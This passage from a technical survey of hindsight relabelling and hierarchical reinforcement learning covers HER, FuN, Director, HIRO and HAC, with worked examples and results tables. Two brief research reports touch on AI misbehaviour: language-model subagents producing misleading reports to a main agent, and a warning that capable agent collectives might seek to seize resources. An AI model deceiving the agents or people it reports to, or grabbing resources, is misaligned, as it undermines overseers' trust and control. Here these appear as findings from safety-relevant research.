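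Suppose the robot jumps 100 times for each of the four possible goals, and HER makes four relabelled copies of every jump. About 100 of the 400 jumps land in square 4, which gives 400 relabelled copies with square 4 as the goal, all of them successes. The buffer also holds the 100 jumps originally aimed at square 4, of which about 25 succeeded. So 425 of the 500 jumps labelled with square 4 are successes. Q-learning therefore values the jump at 0.85 and the robot jumps, although it will miss three times out of four.

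Schroecker and Isbell (2020), in *Universal Value Density Estimation for Imitation Learning and Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trace the error to the Bellman update. The update should average over next states according to p(s′|s, a), the probability of s′ after action a in state s. If the training procedure picks a goal g that the agent reached later, the update instead averages according to p(s′|s, a, g), the same probability given that the agent went on to reach g. In their example, an agent has to walk around a cliff while random disturbances push it sideways. The agent trained with HER takes a short path along the edge, because the episodes in which it falls rarely lower its value estimates for the real goal.

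Plappert and colleagues described a similar problem in 2018, though they had not noticed it in practice. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that the problem exists. They showed that if you add an action to any finite environment that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there, HER always overestimates that action's value. They also proved that HER is unbiased in deterministic environments where every goal can be reached from every starting state, which helps explain why it works so well on simulated robots.

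Several repairs exist, with different costs:

- *ARCHER* (2018) gives relabelled and original goals different weights during training, which aims to reduce the bias.
- Blier and Ollivier calculate the average effect of a very sparse reward directly, so the agent can learn without ever observing one. Their method is unbiased, but its updates are noisier than HER's and it learns less efficiently in deterministic environments.
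- Schroecker and Isbell use the states reached later to train a model of how likely each goal is to follow from each action. They combine this model with ordinary Q-learning on the original goals, taking the larger of the two estimates because both tend to be too low.
- Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, keep relabelling but correct for it. Their value function takes two goals, the one given to the policy and the one used to compute the reward. A second network estimates how likely HER was to pick each reward goal, and the algorithm gives less weight to outcomes that relabelling makes too common.

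Schramm and colleagues tested the correction on a simulated car at a traffic light. The policy trained with ordinary HER ran the red light, while the corrected one waited. On a simulated throwing robot with unpredictable wind, the correction raised the success rate from 55% to 75%. A physical wheeled robot reached six goals out of ten with the correction and four without it, but this sample is too small to be strong evidence on its own. The correction matched HER on the deterministic arm tasks, but it needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update.

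### Hindsight relabelling in 2025 and 2026

Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, call HER the "ubiquitous method" of relabelling for goals with a yes-or-no reward. Methods that learn from fixed recordings also depend on relabelling, and researchers keep modifying it. For example, *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) relabels experience with a set of acceptable goals instead of a single state.

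Matthews and colleagues also found that HER improved results only marginally in Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. They defined 512 goals, such as owning a stone pickaxe, and one state can satisfy many of them at once. Their method returns to Kaelbling's idea of updating every goal from every step, using a network that outputs the values for all 512 goals together. Relabelling each step 512 times would have been 264 times slower. The new method did much better on the hard goals but often worse than the standard methods on the easy ones. On a large maze with a simulated four-legged robot, HER performed about as well as the new method.

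HER's mapping from states to goals is harder to provide when the goal is a sentence, because no simple formula turns a video of a robot into an instruction the robot has carried out. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning*, use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to write the instruction. In one of their examples, a robot told to put a green container in a bowl puts a roll of tape in the bowl instead. The model relabels the attempt as "put the tape in the bowl" and then scores a group of attempts against that instruction, so some can still count as failures. It can also reject an attempt as meaningless or mark the outcome as unclear.

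In simulation, this matched the final performance of GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, with about a fifth as many attempts. It also beat a version of GRPO that rewarded partial progress towards the original instruction. On a physical arm, the success rate rose from 0% to 56% within 160 training attempts, while GRPO alone reached 22%.

GRPO is close to on-policy, so Xu and colleagues had to correct for the change of instruction. The exact correction divides each action's probability under the new instruction by its probability under the old one, then multiplies these ratios over all steps so far. Over a long episode the product is close to zero, with a median of about 2 × 10⁻¹². They used only the current step's ratio, which introduces some bias but makes the updates usable.

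Relabelling is also used to train language models. In *Replay Failures as Successes*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) train models on instructions with several constraints, such as length, format and style. If a response meets only some of them, the training procedure deletes the unmet constraints from the instruction and stores the response as a complete success. *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabels arithmetic problems by replacing the target in the prompt with the answer the model reached.

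*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies the idea to agents that browse websites and use software tools. An agent that compares seven suppliers and finds only one just above the price limit has failed its task, but it has still made a good comparison. One language model writes a new request that the recorded actions do satisfy, and a different model has to agree before the example enters the training data. Fine-tuning on these examples as well as on successes raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone. Training on the same failures with their original requests did far worse, so the improvement came from the new labels and not just from more data. Filtering out badly flawed attempts and adding the second model's check cut the share of wrong labels from 5.9% to 2.9%.

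The Q-learning in the 2017 method can learn from a wasteful step, such as the first flip in the three-bit episode, without learning to repeat it. Fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate the whole record, including the wasteful steps. *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by having the language model rewrite the actions as well as the goal. The agent keeps the shortest plan for each goal as text in its memory, and its weights don't change. In a small grid world where it had to find objects, it earned 80% more reward than a basic agent. Of 40 rewritten plans tested, 34 worked.

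Here the same language model both acts and proposes the alternative goals, so the agent has a larger role in choosing them than in the original HER. It still proposes them only after the attempt ends. For example, an agent that failed to pick up a grey key noted how to reach a grey star it had seen on the way, in case it was later asked for the star.

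## Feudal reinforcement learning and FeUdal Networks: a manager that sets directions

Hindsight relabelling assigns a goal to an attempt after it is over, whereas a manager has to set the goal beforehand. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) proposed rewarding the worker for reaching the manager's goal, even if that goal turns out to be a poor one, and for nothing else.

Their example was a maze on a square grid, where an agent had to find a goal at an unknown location. They divided the grid into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a manager for every region. A manager can order a move to the next region north, south, east or west, or a search of the agent's current region. The level below takes the order as an input, much like the g in π(a|s, g), and gives finer orders. Only the lowest level moves the agent, so each level in between is both a worker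 for the level above and a manager for the level below.

The first of their two rules is reward hiding. A worker told to go east is rewarded for going east, even if the maze's goal lies to the south. If it goes south instead and reaches the goal by accident, it gets no reward. The second rule, information hiding, limits the information available to each level. A worker is not told what task its manager is trying to complete, and a manager observes the maze only at the level of detail at which it gives orders.

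Reward hiding lets the lower levels become competent before the agent has found the goal, since an attempt that fails at the task can still succeed at "go east". Dayan and Hinton also updated a manager's estimates only when every level below had carried out the command it was given. If a manager ordered a move east and the worker went south, the outcome would be misleading evidence about the value of going east.

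In a 32-by-32 maze, the hierarchy at first learned more slowly than ordinary Q-learning because it wasted many moves on impossible or inappropriate orders. It then overtook Q-learning, and the same happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal. They had hardly tuned either method and advised interpreting the comparison with care.

They also acknowledged the method's drawbacks. A worker has to learn to carry out every order, including useless ones, and the fixed regions sometimes made the agent go north when going south was shorter. A worker that had information about the larger task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. The designers had also drawn the regions by hand, so the managers learned which order to give but could not change the set of possible orders.

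### Subgoals as directions in a learned space

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, removed the hand-drawn regions. Their system, FuN, was built at DeepMind and learns its own space of subgoals from images. At each time step t it works as follows:

1. A perception network, which the manager and worker share, turns the image into a vector z_t.
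2. The manager turns z_t into its own latent state s_t. "Latent" means that training, rather than an engineer, determines what the numbers stand for.
3. The manager's recurrent network (a network with a memory) outputs a goal vector g_t, scaled to length 1. The subgoal is therefore a direction in the latent space, with no distance attached.
4. The worker's recurrent network outputs a matrix U_t, which has a row of 16 numbers for each available action.
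5. A linear projection φ compresses the sum of the recent goals into 16 numbers, w_t. The dot product of w_t with each row of U_t gives that action a score, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

The policy is π_t = softmax(U_t w_t). The manager outputs a new goal at every step, but summing the goals over a horizon of c = 10 steps makes the worker's instructions change smoothly.

The projection φ has no bias, the constant that a network layer normally adds to its output. With a bias, training could remove the effect of the goals and leave w_t the same at every step. The manager would then have no effect on the worker, which would act as a flat policy. Without a bias, the only constant output φ can produce for all goals is zero, which would make every action equally likely. Omitting the bias therefore ensures that the goals influence the worker's actions, but not that the worker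 follows them.

Obedience comes from an intrinsic reward:

r_t = (1/c) Σ cos( s_t − s_{t−i}, g_{t−i} ), summed over i = 1 to c

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Each term compares a past goal with the direction the latent state has moved since the manager set that goal.

For example, suppose the latent space has two dimensions and the horizon is two steps. Two steps ago the state was (1, 1) and the goal was (0.6, 0.8). One step ago the state was (1, 5) and the goal was (0.8, 0.6). The state is now (4, 5). Since the older goal was set, the state has moved by (3, 4), which is in the same direction as (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine is 1. Since the newer goal was set, the state has moved by (3, 0), and the cosine with (0.8, 0.6) is 0.8. The worker's reward is the average of the two cosines,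 0.9. A smaller movement of (0.3, 0.4) would also have given a cosine of 1 for the older goal, because only the direction counts.

Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a worker can more reliably shift the latent state in a given direction than move it to an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful from many states. Unlike Dayan and Hinton, they did not hide the task reward from the worker, which maximises the task return plus α times the intrinsic return, with α between 0 and 1.

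### Why the manager does not learn from the worker's gradients

FuN is differentiable throughout, so it could be trained as a single network. After a rewarded action, training would calculate how to change each weight to make that action more likely, and these changes (the gradients) would pass back from the worker through φ to the manager.

Vezhnevets and colleagues block this route because it would leave the goals as "just internal latent variables". The manager would learn to send whatever numbers helped the worker choose good actions. Those numbers need not correspond to any change in the state, so asking whether the worker had achieved them would make no sense.

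The manager learns from the task reward alone, through the update

∇g_t = A_t ∇cos( s_{t+c} − s_t, g_t )

Here A_t, the advantage, is the return the agent received minus the return the manager had predicted. Suppose the goal was (0.6, 0.8) but over the next ten steps the state moved by (4, 3), which is the direction (0.8, 0.6). The update turns the goal for that situation towards (0.8, 0.6) if the return was better than predicted, and away from it if the return was worse. The manager can therefore learn even when the worker doesn't follow the goal, which Dayan and Hinton's managers could not do. The update treats the latent states as fixed, because training might otherwise increase the cosine by distorting the manager's latent space instead of improving its goals.

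The paper calls this rule a transition policy gradient. An ordinary policy gradient would make the manager's successful choices more likely, but the result of each choice depends on ten actions by the worker. Vezhnevets and colleagues avoid modeling those actions by assuming that the direction of the state's movement follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve for directions, centered on the goal direction. The log-probability under this distribution is the cosine plus a constant, so the update above is the correct policy gradient if the assumption holds. The assumption is poor early in training, when the worker hardly follows its goals, but the intrinsic reward should make it more accurate over time.

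### What FuN achieved in games

The main baseline was a flat agent that used an LSTM (a standard recurrent network) and had about as many weights as FuN. The researchers ran 100 experiments for each method with randomly chosen settings and plotted the average of the best five. The comparison is therefore between well-tuned agents and shows little about how each method performs with typical settings.

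Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game with many lethal traps and few rewards. To leave the first room, the player has to fetch a key and open a door, which is worth 400 points. FuN solved this room in under 200 epochs of a million training steps each, while the baseline took more than 300 and then made no further progress until about epoch 900. FuN went on to explore several other rooms and scored up to 2,600 points. Some of this advantage may come from the discount factor, which was 0.999 for FuN's manager and 0.99 for the baseline. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps 37% of its value for FuN's manager, but only about 0.004% for the baseline.

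To interpret the manager's directions, the researchers took the goal at each moment of play and looked for the later state that lay most nearly in that direction. A few states came up repeatedly, including two at the ladder and the key, roughly where Kulkarni and colleagues had placed subgoals by hand in an earlier system. The key earns task reward, but the ladder is useful only for reaching the key, so the ladder is the better candidate for an instrumental subgoal. However, the manager output only directions, and it was the researchers' search that matched them to the ladder.

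In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine with a limited oxygen supply. The researchers took individual goals that the manager had produced and gave each one to the worker for a whole episode. Different goals sent the submarine to different parts of the screen, and one made it surface for air. Surfacing resembles a survival subgoal, but the test shows only that the worker had learned to surface when given a certain input, not that the manager chose this input because the oxygen was running out.

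Results varied across the other games:

| Game | Result |
|---|---|
| Frostbite | the best FuN agent beat all the others by a factor of 7 |
| Ms Pacman, Amidar, Gravitar | FuN was well ahead |
| Enduro | every baseline agent failed completely |
| Hero, Space Invaders | about equal |
| Seaquest, Breakout, Alien | the baseline was ahead |

On Seaquest and Breakout, the baseline did best with a discount of 0.95, which suggests that these games reward quick reactions more than planning. FuN also did better than the baseline on four memory tasks in a 3D environment. In one, the agent had to find a hidden platform in a round pool and then return to it from random starting points. After finding the platform once, FuN searched along a circle at the platform's distance from the centre, while the baseline circled at roughly the same radius every time.

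The researchers then removed or changed one part of FuN at a time. Performance fell significantly when they let the worker's gradients train the manager, replaced the transition policy gradient with a standard one, or used absolute positions rather than directions as goals. A worker rewarded only for obeying the manager, as Dayan and Hinton proposed, did better than these three versions but worse than the full system.

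Shortening the horizon from ten steps to one did less damage than most of the other changes. FuN's manager uses a "dilated" LSTM, which divides its memory into ten groups and updates one group per step, so each group keeps information for longer. The system failed when an ordinary LSTM replaced it. A flat agent with a dilated LSTM was also generally worse than the baseline, so FuN evidently needed both the hierarchy and the dilated memory.

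A transfer test gives some support to the idea that the manager learns where to go and the worker learns how to get there. Atari agents usually repeat each chosen action four times. The researchers stretched the time settings of a FuN agent trained this way by a factor of four, then continued training it without the repeats. On every game tested, it learned faster than agents trained from scratch, while the baseline benefited from transfer only on Ms Pacman.

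### Director: a worker that sees only its subgoal

Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, were unconvinced by FuN. They argued that it had shown no clear benefit over the LSTM baseline, and that giving the worker task reward calls the manager's contribution into question. The first criticism seems too harsh given the results on Montezuma's Revenge and Frostbite. The second is fair, because a worker that sees the task reward can learn to solve a task with little help from its manager. (The developers of HIRO, a system from 2018, also compared their method directly with FuN.)

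Their own system, Director, restores reward hiding. It first learns a world model, a network that compresses images into vectors of 1,024 numbers and predicts how the vectors will change. The manager and worker then train on sequences that this model predicts. Choosing all 1,024 numbers would be hard for the manager, so another network, the goal autoencoder, learns to compress each vector into a code made of eight choices with eight options each, for about 17 million possible codes. Every eight steps the manager picks a code, and the autoencoder expands it into a full vector for the worker to aim at.

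Director's subgoals are therefore target states rather than directions. The worker's reward for state s and goal g is their dot product divided by m², where m is the length of the longer vector. If the goal is (3, 4), the worker earns 1 in state (3, 4). The state (0.6, 0.8) has the same direction, so its cosine with the goal is also 1, but the worker earns only 0.2 there because the state vector is shorter than the goal vector.

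The manager earns the task reward plus a small bonus for reaching states that the autoencoder reproduces badly, since these are likely to be unfamiliar. Hafner and colleagues tested Director on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot sensed only its camera images and joints, and it earned reward only while touching the target. Director learned to reach the target in all four mazes, while Dreamer, a flat agent, managed only the smallest. A flat agent with an exploration bonus did not reliably solve any of them. In another set of tasks, the agent had to step on coloured pads in the right order. Director succeeded with up to six pads, whereas the flat agent with the exploration bonus struggled with five and failed with six.

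The exploration bonus was essential in the mazes, so these results do not show that subgoals alone would have been enough. The bonus had to go to the manager, and giving it to the worker as well made the leg movements too chaotic. On standard tasks that need little planning, Director learned well but did somewhat worse than Dreamer. Adding task reward to the worker's reward closed the gap, which is consistent with the finding from FuN.

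Director's world model can turn a subgoal back into an image. In one maze, these images showed the manager aiming first at a purple wall in the middle, then at the target object, and finally at the wall behind it so that the robot would step onto the target. Klissarov and colleagues count this transparency among the benefits of hierarchy, because people can follow and correct a series of meaningful steps more easily than a stream of joint forces.

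In Crafter, a survival game, the decoded subgoals showed more wood and stone in the inventory. At nightfall, they showed a cave or small island where the agent could hide from monsters. These subgoals look very much like acquiring resources and staying alive, but Crafter directly rewards collecting materials and penalises losing health, so the manager did not have to learn that either is useful for some other purpose.

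Some subgoals described the desired result rather than a step toward it. In Pong, the manager set a higher score on the display as the goal, and the worker had to outplay the opponent to reach it. In a 3D maze where the agent is teleported after collecting the reward, the manager set the teleport animation as the goal. A manager can earn task reward by giving the worker an image of the successful outcome, if the worker is good enough to bring it about.

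### How far ahead a subgoal should be

Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025), in *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*, point out that Director's manager can ask for states that the worker has no way of reaching. Their version, MRS, learns to predict which states the agent could reach in 8, 16, 32 or 64 steps. At each decision, the manager picks one of these distances and a subgoal at that distance, or falls back on an unrestricted subgoal. They compared average scores with those of Director and DreamerV3, a newer flat agent (higher is better):

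| Task | Director | MRS | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, large maze | 1,982 | 2,224 | 0 |
| Robot arm pushing an object | −52 | −36 | −87 |
| Simulated cheetah running | 435 | 866 | 922 |
| Two-legged walker running | 701 | 745 | 856 |

The flat agent was best at running, where the reward arrives continuously and quick adjustments matter, although it trained four times as often. Subgoals clearly helped when rewards were rare. The maze scores of Director and MRS varied too much between runs to show which was better, but MRS nearly doubled Director's score on the cheetah. Versions of MRS restricted to a single distance did much worse there, so the choice of distance seems to explain the gain.

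*When to Re-Plan* (Chadha, 2026) puts FuN's unit directions and cosine reward inside a network that solves grid puzzles, where the worker's "actions" are updates to the network's internal state. Training loss was 1.640 without subgoals, 1.674 when the subgoal was replaced at every update, and 1.544 when it was kept for three updates. But five repeats of the three-update version averaged 1.595 with a standard deviation of 0.045, so its advantage over having no subgoals was no larger than the typical variation between runs. On held-out puzzles the loss fell only from 2.316 to 2.308.

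A manager can also choose latent subgoals by searching through a world model's predictions, but the search is slow. In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, Xiang and Liu (2026) replaced the search with a small network that proposes a subgoal directly, and left the rest of the system unchanged. Success rates rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three simulated control tasks and stayed level on a fourth, while the time spent choosing subgoals fell more than a hundredfold.

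### Reward hiding with many workers

When a hierarchy fails, the manager may have chosen a bad subgoal or the worker may have failed to reach a good one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this the problem of assigning credit across levels. Reward hiding solves the worker's part of the problem by rewarding the worker only for reaching its subgoal. Ahilan and Dayan (2019), in *Feudal Multi-Agent Hierarchies*, applied reward hiding to a manager with several workers acting at once. When the manager had a suitable set of subgoals to choose from, this arrangement performed substantially better than agents that shared one reward, particularly as the number of agents grew.

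A worker rewarded for obeying its manager will follow a harmful instruction as readily as a useful one. *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead rewards each worker according to its manager's advantage, so the worker receives more when the manager's prospects are better than expected. The paper includes a proof, based on some approximations, that workers who maximise this reward also serve the whole group's objective.

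The same problem arises again in teams of language models, where a main agent writes subtasks for subagents. The developers of one such system, Kimi K2.5, trained only the main agent and froze the subagents, partly because it was unclear how to divide the credit. *From Delegation to Coordination* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train both. Each agent's reward starts from the team's result, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. A separate model then judges each subagent's report, so that a subagent can't be penalised for a helpful report when the team fails or rewarded for a misleading one when it succeeds.

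On a benchmark of difficult web searches, their starting model answered 72.5% of questions correctly. Training only the main agent lowered accuracy to 70.4%, and giving every agent the team's result lowered it to 71.0%. Filtering the credit raised accuracy to 73.5% and reduced the share of misleading reports from 12.9% to 9.9%. The gain over the starting model is small, but the comparison suggests that sharing credit carelessly can do harm. Unlike Dayan and Hinton's rule, the filter rewards a report for helping to answer the question, not merely for completing the subtask.

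Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, instead gave one collective reward to a "CEO" agent and up to eight specialists. Average scores on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% during training, so a team can learn without reward hiding. Zarov and colleagues also warn that if performance improves with group size, more capable future collectives may have an instrumental incentive to seize resources. In their own safety tests, no agent took control from humans.

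## HIRO: proposing subgoals while learning from old experience

FuN's manager learned on-policy, from experience that the current worker had just collected. This is a drawback for robots, which collect experience slowly. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced HIRO, a Google Brain system that trains both the manager and the worker from replay buffers. The name stands for "hierarchical reinforcement learning with off-policy correction". Unlike a flat policy, the manager needs this correction because what happened after a past subgoal depended on the worker at that time, and the worker has changed since.

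### Subgoals as changes in position

HIRO's test robot is a simulated four-legged "ant". Every c steps (usually ten), the manager outputs a subgoal g, a desired change in the ant's position, the orientation of its torso and the angles of its limbs. If the ant is in state s, the target is s + g. Unlike FuN's subgoals, these specify a distance as well as a direction, and they are expressed in raw positions instead of a learned latent space.

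A relative subgoal has to be updated as the ant moves, or the target would move with it. After a step from s to s′, the new subgoal is

h(s, g, s′) = s + g − s′

and the worker's intrinsic reward is minus the remaining distance:

r = −‖s + g − s′‖

Suppose the worker is at position 3 on a line and the subgoal is +4, so the target is 7. If the worker steps to 5, the subgoal becomes 3 + 4 − 5 = 2 and the reward is −2. If it then steps to 7, the subgoal and the reward are both 0.

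The manager's reward for each subgoal is the sum of the task rewards over the next c steps. The worker receives no task reward, as in Dayan and Hinton's reward hiding. It gets useful feedback from its first step, before the manager has learned which subgoals are worth setting. Both levels learn with TD3, a more stable version of DDPG, which was the algorithm used with hindsight experience replay.

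The subgoals describe only the ant's own body. In one test task, the ant has to push a block out of its way, but the manager cannot set "the block is out of the way" as a subgoal. It can only send the ant to a position that makes it push the block as it walks.

### Why old data mislead the manager

The worker's old data remain valid because the effect of a joint movement doesn't depend on which policy chose it. Each of the manager's records holds a state, a subgoal, the task reward collected and the state c steps later. The subgoal serves as the action, but its effect depends on the worker, so the manager's old data can become invalid when the worker changes.

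Suppose the manager chooses a subgoal every two steps, and early in training the worker can move at most 1 per step. From position 0, the manager sets a subgoal of 4, and the worker takes two steps and ends at 2. The buffer now records that subgoal 4 led from 0 to 2. Later the worker learns to move up to 2 per step, so the same subgoal would take it to 4. If there is a reward at 4, training on the old record will make the manager undervalue this subgoal, even though it now leads to the reward.

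Researchers call this non-stationarity because, from the manager's point of view, the rules of the environment keep changing. Watanabe, Strong and Eldar (2022), in *SHIRO*, proved that if an update changes the worker's action probabilities by at most ε in every state, the probabilities of the states that follow a subgoal change by at most 2εc. With ε = 0.01 and c = 10, the limit is 0.2. A single small update therefore does little harm, but the worker has been updated many times since an old record was made. HIRO's manager has a buffer of 200,000 decisions of ten steps each, so the oldest go back two million steps.

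### The off-policy correction

HIRO keeps the states and actions in each of the manager's records. Before training on a record, it replaces the stored subgoal with one that would make the current worker likely to take the recorded actions.

The worker's actions include Gaussian noise for exploration, with a standard deviation of 1. The probability that the current worker μ takes the recorded action aᵢ in state sᵢ is therefore proportional to exp(−½‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²), where g̃ᵢ is the candidate subgoal at that step. Multiplying these probabilities over the c steps and taking the logarithm gives

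log probability = −½ Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖² + constant

The best candidate is thus the one with the smallest total squared difference between the recorded actions and the actions the current worker would choose. Only the first subgoal has to be chosen, since the rule h determines the later ones from the recorded states.

In the example, the worker started at 0 and took two steps of +1. For a candidate g̃ between 1 and 2, the current worker would move by g̃ on the first step. The recorded first step ended at 1, so the second subgoal is g̃ − 1, and the current worker would move by that amount. The total squared difference is

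(1 − g̃)² + (1 − (g̃ − 1))² = (1 − g̃)² + (2 − g̃)²

which is smallest at g̃ = 1.5.

| Candidate subgoal | Current worker's actions in the recorded states | Squared difference | Where the current worker would end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (original) | 2, 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 (position reached) | 2, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The best label is 1.5, although the worker reached 2. The correction treats a subgoal as a command that produces behaviour rather than a place the worker reached. A manager trained this way can learn to use a subgoal that the worker never attains, such as a point inside a wall, as long as the attempt earns task reward. This complicates any reading of HIRO's subgoals as instrumental, because a subgoal is useful to the manager if heading for it helps, whether or not reaching it would.

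The last column shows that the correction is only approximate. The relabelled record has subgoal 1.5 leading to 2, but the current worker would stop at 1.5. A label of 2 would have been exactly right. HIRO misses it because it compares actions only in the recorded states, without working out where the current worker would have gone. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023) tried to reduce such errors by running the current worker inside a learned model of the environment and comparing its actions there with the recorded ones.

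Finding the best subgoal exactly would be slow for an ant with many joints, so HIRO compares ten candidates:

- the original subgoal
- the change in state that the worker achieved, s_{t+c} − s_t
- eight random subgoals from a Gaussian distribution centred on that change

In the example, the candidates would be 4, 2 and eight numbers scattered around 2, so HIRO would usually choose one near 1.5. Centring the random candidates on the achieved change assumes that the worker roughly achieves the subgoals it is given.

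Nachum and colleagues also considered a more standard correction that keeps the original subgoal and weights each record by how much more or less likely the current worker is than the old one to take the recorded actions. The correction is unbiased, but the weight is a product of c ratios and varies so widely that the method did not work well. They also tried choosing a subgoal that brings this product close to 1, and a correction that assumes the worker reaches its subgoals. In preliminary tests, neither did better than picking the most likely subgoal.

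### Results on the ant tasks

HIRO's developers tested it on four tasks. In Ant Gather, the ant earns 1 for each apple it collects and loses 1 for each bomb it touches. In Ant Maze, it has to walk round a U-shaped corridor. In Ant Push, a movable block stands between the ant and the target. Walking straight ahead jams the block in the way, so the ant has to go round to the left and push the block to the right. In Ant Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it.

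In the last three tasks, the task reward at each step is minus the distance to the target. This makes Push and Fall hard for a greedy agent, since the correct route begins with a detour. An attempt succeeds if the ant is within 5 units of the target at the end of 500 steps. (The corridor is 8 units wide.)

The table gives the score for Gather and the success rate for the other tasks, averaged over ten runs:

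| Method | Gather | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| FuN, re-implemented | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HIRO with a learned goal space | 0.03 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HIRO with FuN-style manager training | 0.41 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.01 |
| HIRO with FuN's cosine reward | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| SNN4HRL | 1.92 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| VIME | 1.42 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |

SNN4HRL first trains a set of varied walking skills and then a manager to switch between them. VIME is a flat method with an exploration bonus. Both had more training data than HIRO, and VIME matched HIRO on Gather after more than 25 million steps.

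The FuN results are weak evidence against FuN itself. Its code was not public, so Nachum and colleagues imitated it by modifying HIRO. They left out the dilated LSTM because the ant's observations already contain the necessary information, but Vezhnevets and colleagues had found this memory essential in the games they tested. FuN was also designed to learn a goal space from images, because raw images make poor goals. The ant's coordinates already work well as a goal space, so learning another one only delays the worker's training.

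The "FuN-style manager training" row is the closest the study comes to testing labels based on places reached rather than on commands. In that version, the researchers replaced each stored subgoal with a random point close to the change that the worker had achieved, and ignored which actions the current worker would take. Success fell from 0.99 with HIRO's own labels to 0 on Maze, and from 0.66 to 0.01 on Fall. The extra noise in the labels may account for some of the drop.

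Further experiments changed other parts of HIRO:

- Without any correction, the system still did quite well, but the correction gave a significant benefit on Push and Fall.
- The researchers also trained the worker alone for two million steps and then froze it, which removes the non-stationarity. This was worse than HIRO on the navigation tasks, probably because the worker needs different skills in parts of the environment that it reaches only later. On Gather it was better than HIRO, so the correction had not fully solved the problem.
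- Relabelling the worker's experience with random goals sped up early learning, but performance soon levelled off.
- A flat policy made almost no progress. (Later experiments examined which benefits of hierarchy explain such gaps.)

Watanabe and colleagues later found that HIRO kept exploring the same areas, so they rewarded its manager for varying its subgoals. Their version learned faster on the Maze, Push and Fall tasks, though they ran each method only three times.

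### HAC: training the manager as if the worker were perfect

In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) developed a different way to handle non-stationarity, the Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC). HAC can have more than two levels, and each level above the lowest gives the one below it target states as subgoals. These higher levels learn as if the levels beneath them were already optimal, so it doesn't matter that the lower levels are still changing.

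HAC does this with "hindsight actions". Suppose a robot in state s₀ is trying to reach a flag. The manager sets a subgoal, but after five steps the worker has ended in s₁ instead. HAC stores the record as though the manager had set s₁ as the subgoal. A perfect worker given that subgoal would have reached it, since the robot has just shown that s₁ can be reached in five steps.

The stored reward must not depend on the worker's route, because a perfect worker might have taken a different one. HAC therefore uses the same reward as hindsight experience replay, which is 0 if the state reached satisfies the goal and −1 otherwise. It also relabels goals in hindsight at every level.

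Hindsight actions train the manager only on subgoals that the worker has reached, so the value estimates for distant subgoals can stay too high. HAC addresses this with subgoal testing. On a fraction of the manager's decisions, the levels below act without exploration noise, and the manager receives a large penalty if they miss the subgoal. The tests use the current worker, so they also discourage subgoals that a perfect worker could reach but this one can't yet.

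For the two steps of +1, HAC would use the label 2, while HIRO's correction gives 1.5. HAC's label is more accurate here because the current worker reaches its subgoals. HIRO's method has the advantage when the worker consistently falls short. Suppose the worker covers only half the remaining distance on each step. Given the subgoal 2, it would move 1 and then 0.5, ending at 1.5, so HAC's label would overstate what that subgoal achieves. HIRO's best label would be 2.5, which takes this worker to 1.875, much closer to the recorded 2.

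Wang and colleagues similarly object that HAC's labels fit the past worker rather than the current one. This objection is strongest early in training and weakens as the worker gets closer to the perfect one that HAC assumes.

The restriction on rewards is a more lasting limitation. *Hierarchical Time-Aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (Liu and Jing, 2026) gives the example of two workers that reach the same place but collect task rewards of 1 and 10 on the way. In Ant Gather, one ant might walk past the apples while another picks them up. A label that records only the destination would be the same for both journeys, even though their rewards differ.

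Levy and colleagues report that HAC beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks, and that three-level agents did better than two-level agents, which did better than flat ones. These results are compatible with HIRO's success on the ant tasks because HAC was built for tasks that give a reward only at the goal, and HIRO has no hindsight goals to help it there. HIRO can use any task reward that adds up along the way.

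### Keeping subgoals within reach

HIRO's manager can set subgoals up to 10 units away in each horizontal direction, even if a wall is in the way. Much of its exploration therefore goes into subgoals that the worker cannot reach in time. In *Generating Adjacency-Constrained Subgoals in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2020) introduced HRAC, which restricts the manager to subgoals that the worker can reach before the manager sets the next one.

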